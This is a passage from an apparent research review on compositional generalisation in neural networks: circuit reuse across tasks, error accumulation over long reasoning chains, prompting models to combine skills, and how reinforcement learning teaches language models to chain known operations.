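Choosing which weights to keep is a kind of training, so the search could create a subroutine that the network never used. Lepori and colleagues therefore repeated the search on networks with random weights. The patterns differed significantly from those in the random networks in all but three cases, one of which was counting. Pre-training made the parts of BERT-Small more reliably separable but gave no clear benefit in the image networks.

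These experiments are good evidence that some learned solutions have parts, but they do not test whether a network would use the same part in another task. Lepori and colleagues describe earlier work by Csordás and colleagues that came closer to testing this. It found that a subnetwork that solved one portion of a compositional dataset often failed on other portions. However, it did not search for individual operations, such as "repeat", so it could have missed a reusable operation inside a larger subnetwork.

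### More than the textbook circuit

Researchers who know which operations to expect may stop looking once they find them. Musat and colleagues trained five-layer, attention-only transformers with one head per layer on two-hop induction. They described the weights as a sum of 1,428 simple units, such as "attend to the previous position". They then removed units one at a time, always choosing the least harmful removal, until any further removal would have raised the loss above a set limit.

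The search left seven units in one network. Four of them are what we would expect from a chain of two induction-head lookups. One attends to the previous position, two find matches, and one reads out the answer. The other three are not part of any standard account. In a second network, the search left the four expected units and one extra.

| What remains | Accuracy, first network | Accuracy, second network |
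|---|---:|---:|
| The whole trained network | 0.938 | 0.906 |
| All 1,428 units | 0.953 | 0.906 |
| The units left by the search | 0.922 | 0.844 |
| The four expected units only | 0.594 | 0.719 |

The paper's main text describes the extra units as reducing attention to irrelevant tokens, with marginal benefit. The appendix, which gives these accuracies, describes the effect as much more than a slight refinement, and the fall from 0.922 to 0.594 supports that description. However, the accuracies are for isolated circuits, and other units in the whole network might make up for the loss of the extra ones.

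A textbook circuit can therefore be present and causally important without being enough to do the task well. This matters for reuse because another task could share the four expected units but lack the support that makes them accurate. The two networks also carried out the same task differently. In the second, judging by its units, each item's position appears to look up its own successor in layer 2, and the last position appears to copy the result in layer 3, much as in the doubling construction of Sanford and colleagues. A researcher who knew only the first network's circuit might look for the lookups in the wrong layers.

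A simplified account of a network can still be accurate enough to control it. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, studied a small transformer that scored 94% on combinations of words and functions absent from training. For example, if the input pairs A with red, B with blue, D with pink, and "B S D" with "pink blue pink", the correct output for "A S B" is "blue red blue".

They found that it did this in three steps. It turned the example into a pattern of positions (third, first, third), attached the new words to those positions, and read out their colours in that order. The same heads did this for a whole family of functions, without representing what any particular function means. The researchers confirmed this account by editing activations, which changed the outputs as predicted. However, they had deliberately reduced the circuit to the smallest sufficient set of heads,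 and the network also contained redundant heads that partly did the same work.

### A countdown in a large language model

Researchers don't know in advance which tasks might share a step in a language model. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, began with one task and then searched for others. They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write a sentence that had a given number of words and ended in a given word, such as "telescope".

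To find where the model kept the target length, they copied activations at the token "-word" (as in "10-word") from a prompt that asked for a short sentence into one that asked for a longer sentence. From about layer 4 to layer 18, this made the model much more likely to write the final word at the shorter length. After layer 18 it had almost no effect, so layer 18 had to be where the model last read the length from that token.

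Three heads in that layer did nearly all of the reading. One was most active early in the sentence, one in the middle and one at the end, and their combined output peaked just before the target length. Their queries carried the current position and their keys the target length. In two of the heads, query and key matched best when the position and target length were equal, so the countdown is another use of the matching operation that attention performs in retrieval.

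The model also used these heads when it had to infer the length. Dunefsky and colleagues gave it two random strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters and the start of a third. They replaced the activations at the end of the first two strings with activations from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then usually predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. The heads' keys represented length similarly for sentences, random strings and DNA sequences.

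Finally, the researchers built probes from layer 18's attention output and ran them on a large collection of ordinary text. The probes gave high readings near the ends of tweets, table cells, lists of coin tosses and the long codes that computers use to verify files.

This is strong evidence that the heads count down in the two tasks tested with transplants. The evidence for the other tasks is weaker, because a high reading shows only that the activations resemble those near the end of a planned sentence, and the researchers selected the examples by hand. They also made each transplant within a single kind of task. Copying a length from a DNA prompt into a sentence prompt would test sharing more directly. So would removing the three heads and checking whether the model misjudges the ends of sentences, tweets and table cells but can still do tasks that need no countdown.

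### Transport, installation and composition

In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) moved activations between contexts to test whether a coding model represents what a program should do separately from the programming language it should be written in.

Each prompt described a program and ended with the same text. After the model had read the prompt, the researchers blocked its attention to the description, so it had to write the program from the activations stored at the shared ending. Among 26 models, the ones best at coding could often still write the program, and the researchers chose three of them for the main tests.

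To change "add the digits" into "multiply the digits", they subtracted the stored activations for the first function from those for the second and averaged the difference over several languages. If they wanted to change a Java prompt, they left Java out of this average. They then used such edits in three tests:

- *Transport* replaces one function with another in a prompt that specifies both a function and a language.
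- *Installation* adds a function to a prompt that specifies only a language.
- *Composition* adds a function and a language, from two separately calculated edits, to a prompt that specifies neither.

A program had to pass six tests to count as correct. Function and language edits from other contexts generally recovered most of the effect of edits calculated in the same context, and composing the two also worked well. Pythia-6.9B, an older model with little training on code, showed no such effects. Adding a third edit, for whether the program should use recursion or iteration, was much harder. The experiments covered only four programming tasks, which the researchers chose because the models could do them without rereading the description. The prompts also described each function in identical words, which probably raised the scores.

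In another experiment, the model read one example program, and the researchers copied the model's stored activations into a prompt that asked for a different language. The model could usually write the program in the new language. When Gemma-4-31B could see an example in the requested language, it repeated the example exactly in 39 of 40 runs. When it had only the copied activations, it wrote a correct program in 32 of 40 runs and never reproduced the example, so the activations did not simply hold a copy of it.

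Unlike the countdown results, these results meet the transplant criterion across contexts. But they provide little evidence about chains of steps, because the function and the programming language are independent choices, like the bijections and permutations that direct models learned to combine.

Christensen and colleagues also showed how such a test can miss reusable representations. They trained small transformers on artificial data in which eight "languages" shared three functions. Composition succeeded in 99% of trials when the transformer could attend only to the eight most recent tokens, and in 9% when it could attend to everything. Both kinds predicted the data about equally well. The transformer with full attention didn't need to store the task at the shared ending, because it could attend to the original tokens. When the researchers blocked that attention, it did badly even with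 its own prompt. It may have had reusable representations somewhere else.

### Merging the circuits of two sub-tasks

Arithmetic offers a test in which one step depends on the result of another. In (61 − 45) × 45, a model has to subtract before it can multiply. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found one circuit for addition and subtraction and another for multiplication and division. They merged these into a *union circuit* and compared it with the circuit for two-step problems.

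They ranked the connections in each circuit by estimated importance and counted how many of the top ones appeared in both. As controls, they compared the addition circuit with the circuits for multiplication and for continuing number sequences.

| Circuits compared | Shared, top 100 | Shared, top 500 | Shared, top 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Union and two-step | 69 | 259 | 470 |
| Addition and multiplication | 51 | 187 | 357 |
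| Addition and sequences | 42 | 156 | 286 |

The union circuit shares more with the two-step circuit than the controls share with each other, but about half of the two-step circuit's top 500 connections are missing from the union's top 500. Some of the missing connections may pass the result of the first step to the second, which neither sub-task requires. The controls also compare single circuits, whereas the union combines two. A fairer control would merge the circuits of two other tasks that use numbers and compare that union with the two-step circuit.

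Wang and colleagues then used the circuits to guide fine-tuning. They picked the five layers whose connections changed most and gave those layers more trainable weights. Accuracy on two-step problems was 67.2% when they chose the layers using the two-step circuit, 65.5% using the union of the two sub-task circuits, and 62.3% choosing at random. The union is therefore a useful guide to which layers to train. This does not show that the model solves two-step problems by running the two sub-task circuits in turn, because two circuits can lie in the same layers without using the same connections.

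### How the answer depends on the size of the parts

Other comparisons have found even more overlap. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared a task about who receives something in a sentence with one about the colours of objects, and found that their circuits in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of their attention heads. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) compared circuits for ten operations on strings and found that similar operations had overlapping circuits.

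Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, point out that such overlap could come from either a shared algorithm or components that every task needs. They examined six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions, in five language models. They analysed each task at the level of attention heads and MLP blocks (the parts of a layer that process each position separately), and at the finer level of individual neurons inside the MLP blocks.

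For each of 1,000 inputs per task, they estimated the importance of every part of the model and kept the top 10% as that input's circuit. They defined the task's circuit as the parts found in at least half of these input circuits. They then measured how much of each input's circuit was also in the task's circuit.

The models mostly reused the same components from one addition problem to another (median 88.6%), but hardly any of the same neurons (median 3.9%). A whole MLP block counts as reused even if the model uses different neurons in it each time. The models had between 234 and 1,188 components but at least 229,376 neurons, so measuring reuse by component leaves much less room for differences.

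These percentages compare inputs within one task. To compare tasks, Li and Subramani removed each task's circuit and measured how much accuracy fell on that task and on the other five. When circuits were made of components, removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. The difference was 29.4 points when circuits were made of neurons. The components that recur across inputs therefore mostly serve all six tasks, while the neurons that distinguish tasks rarely recur.

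This weakens both the first and second kinds of evidence. Two tasks can share components, and both can perform worse when those components are removed, without sharing a sub-step. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mainly attended to the start of the text. Li and Subramani note that such widely shared components could still be a form of reuse, since many tasks need general operations such as retrieval. Overlap alone can't show which operation a shared component performs.

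Addition was an exception. The components found only in its circuit accounted for 95% of its accuracy, and removing them reduced accuracy on the other tasks by only 25%. Task-specific components can therefore exist at the coarse level, but researchers need to compare unrelated tasks to recognise them.

Measured overlap also depends on the method for estimating importance. Li and Subramani defined overlap as the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. At the component level, two methods applied to the same task gave circuits with an overlap of 0.23, while one of those methods applied to two different tasks gave an average of 0.56. Percentages of shared components are therefore not comparable between studies that used different methods.

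### Whether shared parts predict success

Shared parts would be more useful evidence if they predicted which new problems a model can solve. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 13 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. The models attempted problems written in digits, such as 44 + 22, and the same problems in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4% for digits, 36.4% for English, 17.9% for Spanish and 6.8% for Italian.

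In every model, the digit circuit overlapped most with the English circuit, then the Spanish and then the Italian. Models with more overlap also tended to be more accurate. The correlation was 0.75 for English, 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, though the Italian correlation was not statistically significant. The relationship also held within models, where differences in overall ability between models cannot explain it. In 12 of the 13, the model relied more on the digit circuit for English problems it got right than for those it got wrong.

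A model that hardly used its circuit for digits almost always got the answer wrong, but a model that did use it could still go wrong in other ways. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) adds that only a small core of arithmetic neurons is shared across symbols, code and word problems, and that less important neurons are more specific to one format. Both papers test whether a model can do a familiar calculation in a different form, which is easier than combining familiar calculations in a new order.

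Liu (2025), in *Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers*, comes closer to testing new combinations, using sequences generated by nested rules. The layers became more specialised during training, and this correlated with how well the models generalised. Longer training could have caused both, so the correlation does not show that one produced the other.

The most direct evidence comes from *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026), which trained a two-layer transformer to add numbers or variables, with sums wrapping around after 58. Given b = 17, for example, the transformer had to answer 14 + b with 31. During training, some variables appeared in only one of the two positions in the sum, so b might appear only as the second number. The transformer scored 99.6% on sums that put these variables in the other position and 99.4% on pairs of numbers it had never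 added.

The researchers found that attention replaced each variable with its value and that the same MLP block then did the addition, whether the sum contained variables or only numbers. The vectors entering this block were very similar for "3 + 4" and for "b + 4" with b set to 3. When they isolated the addition component and gave it every possible pair of numbers, it added 99.94% of them correctly.

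The transformer learned to add before it learned to look up variables. For thousands of training steps, it handled familiar positions well but failed when one variable appeared in a position where it had not appeared during training. It did not attend strongly enough to that variable, so the correct value did not reach the addition component. Accuracy on these new combinations rose as this attention strengthened. In this case, the transformer needed both a working shared component and a strong enough connection to it to handle new combinations.

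Exoo and colleagues analysed the mechanism in only one training run, although a second run showed similar jumps in accuracy. Like Tang and colleagues, they studied a network that eventually succeeded. To find out how well shared components predict success, researchers would need to measure them in many networks trained on the same task, including ones that never learn to handle new combinations.

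## Models that write out their steps and are trained by reinforcement

A model that answers directly may need a second copy of a fact to use it later in a chain, but a model that writes out its steps needs only one. Each result it writes passes through every layer again, so each step takes a single retrieval and the same weights handle every step. Ramesh et al. and Pruthi et al. both found that small networks failed on new sequences of bijections when they answered directly, but were almost perfect when they wrote out the steps.

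The model must still choose the right next step. In PEN, for instance, a model that has written ab4fq could next find the word that begins with fq or copy the word to the right. It must also avoid errors, because later steps use whatever it has written.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors at different steps are independent. Its chance of completing 20 steps without an error is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Over 100 steps, it is about 37%.

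Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same reasoning to find how long a chain a model can complete. If p is its accuracy on one step and s is the success rate we require, the longest chain is about

ln s / ln p.

A model with 99% accuracy on each step can complete a chain of 69 steps half the time, and one with 99.9% accuracy can complete 693 steps at the same success rate. An improvement of less than one percentage point on single steps makes the longest chain ten times as long, but it would barely change scores on a benchmark of short problems.

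The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects an error. To test how accuracy changes along a chain, Sinha and colleagues gave language models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers supplied the knowledge and the plan, so the model only had to carry out the steps.

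All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group tested, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, but accuracy on individual turns declined as the task went on.

The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors this history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Even models with more than 200 billion weights, which were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, did worse when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect *self-conditioning*. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way also continues a pattern of mistakes.

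Qwen3's thinking models, which were trained by reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before answering, showed no self-conditioning, the tendency to make more errors after seeing their own earlier ones. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. This could be due to the training or to the removal of earlier reasoning from the text at each turn. Removing earlier turns also reduced self-conditioning in models without thinking.

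*LEAD* (2026) gave models the solution strategy for long algorithmic puzzles and found that errors were concentrated on a few hard steps. If 19 of 20 steps never fail and the remaining one fails 20% of the time, average accuracy per step is still 99%, and the model completes 80% of chains, close to the earlier 82%. But only improvement on the failing step would raise the completion rate.

### Prompting models to follow pointers

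Thomm and colleagues tested H1, the hypothesis that a constant number of examples is enough, on the PEN and PERM tasks. They prompted GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro, then the leading models from OpenAI and Google, without changing their weights, so the models had to work out and carry out each task from the prompt alone.

GPT-4 scored 0% on PEN with every text prompt. Thomm and colleagues began with eight examples of inputs and answers, then added a description of the task and a request to work step by step. They also wrote out the steps in the examples. One version followed the whole chain first and then found the neighbours. Removing the attention traps helped GPT-4 choose more words correctly, but it still got no complete answer right. Gemini-Pro also scored 0% throughout.

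GPT-4 reached 19% when it could write and run code. In the 20 attempts the researchers examined, every program ran and contained the correct input, but most gave a wrong answer. GPT-4 never checked its program against the solved examples in the prompt, although this would have exposed many errors.

PERM was easier. The best prompt numbered all the words, so that GPT-4 could tell whether a match led left by comparing two numbers, and showed how to calculate the counts. With this prompt, GPT-4 scored 42% and Gemini-Pro 9%. GPT-4 matched the words correctly about 95% of the time, so it struggled mostly with the counting. Thomm and colleagues point out that a model given this much help is carrying out a hand-written algorithm and does not have to discover how the sub-tasks fit together.

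They also tried o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It could not infer PEN from examples, but it scored 70% when the prompt described the procedure and asked for steps. So GPT-4's failure does not show a general limit of models that write out their steps. A model can fail this test by misunderstanding the rule or by making mistakes while following it. The difference between o1-preview's two results suggests that it had more trouble working out the rule than following it.

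These models are now old, but Sinha and colleagues' dictionary task provides newer figures for a related ability. In one experiment, they gave each model a list of words in a single prompt and searched for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column is calculated from their figures, assuming independent errors.

| Model | Longest list | Implied errors per step |
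|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | about 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | about 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | about 1 in 540 |

Written reasoning accounted for much of this ability. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps when it had to answer directly, while R1, its thinking version, managed more than 100. All the companies in the table have released stronger models since 2025, so the figures probably understate what the best models can now do.

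But the task is easier than PEN in that the prompt lists every word to look up. No lookup depends on the result of another, and the model can add the numbers in any order. The experiment measures how reliably a model repeats a retrieval and an addition, but gives little evidence about whether it can choose the next retrieval for itself.

### Showing the sub-tasks in the prompt

In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that including examples of the sub-tasks in the prompt usually made models worse at the composite task. Such examples should help a model that can combine skills from a prompt.

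In one of their nine tasks, an asterisk means "replace each word with its opposite" and a hash sign means "swap the two words". The correct answer to "* Rich Humble #" is "Proud Poor". The prompt contained examples of each operation alone and of both together, in random order. The researchers tested 12 openly available models, including several versions of Llama and Mistral.

More composite examples improved accuracy, but more examples of the separate operations generally reduced it. For Llama-13B, average accuracy fell by 7.5% when the number of examples of each operation rose from 2 to 30. The models often performed only one operation, and did so more often when the prompt contained more examples of it. They seemed to treat the simple examples as alternative possibilities for the whole task, instead of as parts of it.

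Including the intermediate result in the composite examples did not reliably fix this. A model might find the opposites correctly in the first step, then apply both operations in the second, turning the opposites back into the original words.

To fix this, the researchers labelled the steps by rewriting every example in the format of the full task, with question marks for the missing steps. An example of swapping then had a question mark as its first step, its input as the second and its output as the third. With 30 examples of each operation and two composite examples, Mistral 8x7B scored 71.2% without written steps, 77.6% with them and 87.5% with the labelled format. The labelled format beat ordinary written steps in 11 of the 12 models.

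Liu and colleagues also analysed an idealised learner. The number of examples it needs grows in proportion to the number of steps if it treats the composite task as a whole, but only with the logarithm of the number of steps if it knows which step each simple example belongs to.

This suggests another possible reason why sub-tasks helped so little in Thomm and colleagues' training experiments. Each training example began with a label identifying its task, but nothing in the data connected the label for reverse copying with the *left* step of PEN. Liu and colleagues changed prompts, not weights, so testing this explanation would require a training experiment with labelled steps.

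### Rewarding chains of two functions

Reinforcement learning is another way for a model to learn to combine its skills, because it rewards correct final answers without showing which skill to use at each step.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine functions it already knows. They first trained a language model to predict the output of individual string transformations. They then rewarded it for correct answers to problems that applied one transformation to the result of another. The model learned to solve unseen combinations of two functions, as well as longer chains, which the reinforcement learning had not included.

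The ability also carried over to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's separate skills. It did not need to practise combining them. Memorised combinations of string functions would not easily explain this transfer, which suggests that the model had learned something general about carrying a result from one step to the next.

In a post about the work, Yuan and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on single functions made the model excellent at those functions but did not teach it to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) found much the same with mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning often raised accuracy on separate skills above 69%, but in almost all cases the models still failed on problems that needed two of those skills together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* concludes from similar results that training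 data should favour multi-step problems with checkable answers over isolated drills.

Yuan and colleagues found that next-token training on the same data as the reinforcement learning produced neither the longer chains nor the transfer. This suggests that the benefit came from the training method as well as the data, which is consistent with the gains Kong and colleagues found when they added reinforcement learning to supervised training. But next-token training can teach composition in other conditions. Ramesh and colleagues used it to train step-by-step models from random weights, and those models learned to compose.

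The results also seem to conflict with *Select and Improve*, where reinforcement learning on chains failed unless the supervised data had included chains of two problems. The paper acknowledges the conflict. One likely reason is that its reinforcement learning started with chains of three to five problems, while Yuan and colleagues used chains of two. A model that seldom combines two steps correctly will hardly ever complete five, so it may never receive a reward.

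### New arrangements of the same operations

A problem may require a longer chain that repeats a known way of combining steps, or it may require the steps to be combined in a new arrangement. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora distinguished these two cases using Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine a set of numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 3, 2 and 2 can be combined to reach 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4.

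Each answer corresponds to a tree showing which operations act on the results of others. The researchers grouped answers that differed only in the order of the terms in an addition or multiplication, then generated puzzles so that each kind of tree was about equally common. In the usual datasets, simple sums are far more common than expressions with division, so it is hard to tell whether a structure is difficult or just unfamiliar.

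Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights were trained by reinforcement learning on puzzles with three or four numbers. The models improved on larger puzzles too. With 32 attempts at each puzzle, they solved 68% to 75% of those with five numbers and 41% to 45% of those with six.

To test whether the model could learn new arrangements, Park and colleagues removed every puzzle built on the pattern A ÷ B + C, including its four-number extensions, from the reinforcement training. The 1.5-billion-weight model still learned to use the missing patterns correctly, starting with the three-number version. Before this training, it could write expressions of this kind, but it very rarely wrote one that solved the puzzle it was given. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning taught the model when to use an arrangement it had not practised during that stage.

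The arrangement of an expression also affected difficulty. In 6 ÷ (1 − 3 ÷ 4) = 24, the model has to write "6 ÷" before the complicated part that makes this a good start. Park and colleagues call such expressions right-heavy. In a left-heavy expression the complicated part comes first, and in a balanced one each side has two numbers. The table gives the share of correct answers when a model used a four-number pattern with division as its last operation.

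| Arrangement | 1.5 billion weights | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Balanced | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Left-heavy | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| Right-heavy | 61% | 76% | 80% |

The researchers attribute the difference to the need to plan ahead. Left-heavy and right-heavy expressions are equally deep, so depth can't explain why the smallest model did so much worse on one kind than the other. But the difference was only one to three points in the larger models, and with subtraction the largest model did slightly better on right-heavy expressions, so the difficulty may be less fundamental than the paper suggests.

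They looked for the same pattern in Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a model that writes mathematical proofs a computer can check. Proofs with the harder part second made up 35% of its supervised training data but 29% of the proofs it wrote after reinforcement learning. The model from before reinforcement learning was unavailable, so this comparison can't show that reinforcement learning caused the difference.

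### Chaining ordinary mathematics problems

*Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to ordinary mathematics problems by making the answer to one problem an input to another. For example, the first problem might ask for the sum of all n for which |2n − 7| = 3, and the answer is 7. In the combined problem, X is this sum, Y is X − 6, and Y replaces a 1 in the second problem. The model has to solve the first problem to find Y, but the reward depends only on the answer to the second.

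The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 to 30 billion weights, either on 12,000 original problems or on about 199,000 chains of two built from them. They then tested the models on chains of three:

| Model size | Trained on original problems | Trained on chains of two |
|---|---:|---:|
| 4 billion weights | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

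The chains of three use the same unusual wording as the chains of two, so some of this gain may come from familiarity with the format. The gains on ordinary benchmarks don't have this problem. With 12,000 chains, the same number as the original problems, the 4-billion-weight model's average over six benchmarks rose from 28.1% to 30.3%, and the 30-billion-weight model's rose from 29.2% to 40.7%.

Part of the benefit of chaining problems could come from the added difficulty alone. Late in training on the original problems, the smallest model solved about 75% of them on every attempt. Problems that the model always solves provide no learning signal, because reinforcement learning needs some attempts to do better than others. Chaining these problems makes them hard enough to provide a signal again.

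Two controls help separate difficulty from composition. When Xu and colleagues paired two problems without linking them, the 4-billion-weight model averaged only 24.8%. When they supplied the intermediate value, it averaged 28.0%, no better than with the original problems. The model therefore benefited from having to find and use the value. But supplying the value also makes the problem easier, so the second control does not completely rule out difficulty as the explanation.

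The models seemed to follow the chain. They got better at finding the intermediate value during training, and only 0.43% of the attempts examined reached the correct final answer with a wrong intermediate value.

### When no attempt succeeds

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the solutions a model finds. *Primitives and Paths* measured how much this matters, using two operations on strings of five digits. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying them to 12345 in that order gives 23451 and then 53451. Each test problem used two to four operations, with at least one of each kind.

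Three small language models learned both operations almost perfectly but solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. Some versions then received 100 or 300 composed examples before reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of single attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Composed examples | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% |
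| | 100 | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| | 300 | 75.1% | 98.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% | 47.6% |
| | 100 | 54.8% | 97.9% |
| | 300 | 96.0% | 98.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| | 100 | 4.6% | 31.1% |
| | 300 | 19.2% | 86.8% |

Knowing the primitives was not enough for reinforcement learning to work well on the two Qwen models, but adding a few hundred composed examples made it very effective. Gemma improved without composed examples. According to its training records, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning. These rare successes were apparently enough for reinforcement learning to start working.

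Gemma's result also shows how easily a test can miss a rare ability. Each model made 9,600 attempts across the 150 test problems. A model that succeeds once in every 3,200 attempts on average would still have about a 5% chance of failing all 9,600, so a score of zero doesn't establish that a model can't combine its primitives.

The experiment also shows how a decompositionality test that checks an operation separately could miss a step that a model can already use. Some models learned the second operation only from composed examples. After 300 of these, they could use the operation in a few complete solutions but almost never when asked for it alone. Reinforcement learning then raised their success on compositions to between 17% and 40%.

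### Creating an ability or making it more frequent

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates an ability to compose or makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce.

The second view relies mainly on tests that allow several attempts. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, compared supervised and reinforcement-trained models on standard tests of new combinations. One was a version of SCAN, in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice and turn left" into actions and must produce longer action sequences than it saw in training. On one attempt, the supervised model scored 11.0%, and a model rewarded for exact answers scored 18.6%. With ten attempts, both scored 23.8%. The supervised model could already find about as many correct answers, but it ranked them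 too low. Its wrong answers were also more likely than the other model's to reproduce fragments common in the training data.

Yuan and colleagues reply that this pattern appears only on tasks where the original model already does well when given several attempts. Some results in *Primitives and Paths* support them. For Qwen3-1.7B with 100 composed examples, reinforcement learning raised the share of problems solved within 64 attempts from 18.0% to 48.2%. Training therefore did more than reduce the number of attempts the model needed on problems it could already solve within that limit.

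The two views are easier to reconcile if we consider single steps as well as whole solutions. Suppose a model can compute every function but applies the right one next only 10% of the time. It completes 1% of two-function chains, so it has about a 15% chance of earning a reward in 16 attempts. It completes only one in 100,000 five-function chains, so even 64 attempts would almost always fail. If training on two-function chains raises the chance of applying the right function at each step to 90%, and this improvement carries over to longer chains, the model will complete 59% of five-function chains.

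Training has only made the model perform each step correctly more often, but as a result it can complete five-function chains, which in practice it could not do before. The calculation also shows why training should start with short chains, where the model succeeds often enough to learn.

The test of reuse is whether the improved step carries over to chains that never earned a reward. The results on Yuan and colleagues' longer chains and on the missing Countdown patterns are good evidence that it can. Fu and Liu's results are evidence that on some tasks most of the gain comes from better ranking. None of these results supports the claim that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine steps when it never does so by chance, and the two Qwen models that stayed at zero are direct evidence against that claim for ordinary rewards.

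### What unknown training data hides

All the language models in this section were pretrained on large amounts of text, most of it unknown to the researchers who tested them. This makes both success and failure harder to interpret than in a network trained from random weights.

A model may fail a test because it lacks a primitive. Thomm and colleagues assumed that GPT-4 had learned the operations in PEN, but they could not inspect its training data. A model may also succeed because it has practised similar tasks. Removing a Countdown pattern from reinforcement learning did not remove it from the model's earlier training, where expressions such as 8 ÷ 2 + 3 must have been common. Generating new problems, as Sinha and colleagues did, prevents a model from recalling the answers, but it may still have practised the procedure.

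Artificial functions with unfamiliar names, like those of Kong and colleagues, solve part of this problem, because success on new combinations shows that a model can chain newly learned functions. But computer code is full of functions applied to the results of other functions, and the model may have learned how to chain functions from millions of such examples. If so, the experiment tests how well the model uses an existing ability to compose, not how that ability arose.

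For the same reason, pre-trained models can't provide a proper data-efficiency comparison. If a model learns to combine two functions from 100 examples, the true total also includes every relevant example from its earlier training, which nobody has counted. One way to test whether that earlier training matters would be to pre-train one model on a set of text and another on the same text with nested function calls and similar material removed, then give both the training that Yuan and colleagues used. If only the model that had seen nested calls learned to compose, its success would depend on earlier practice at chaining.
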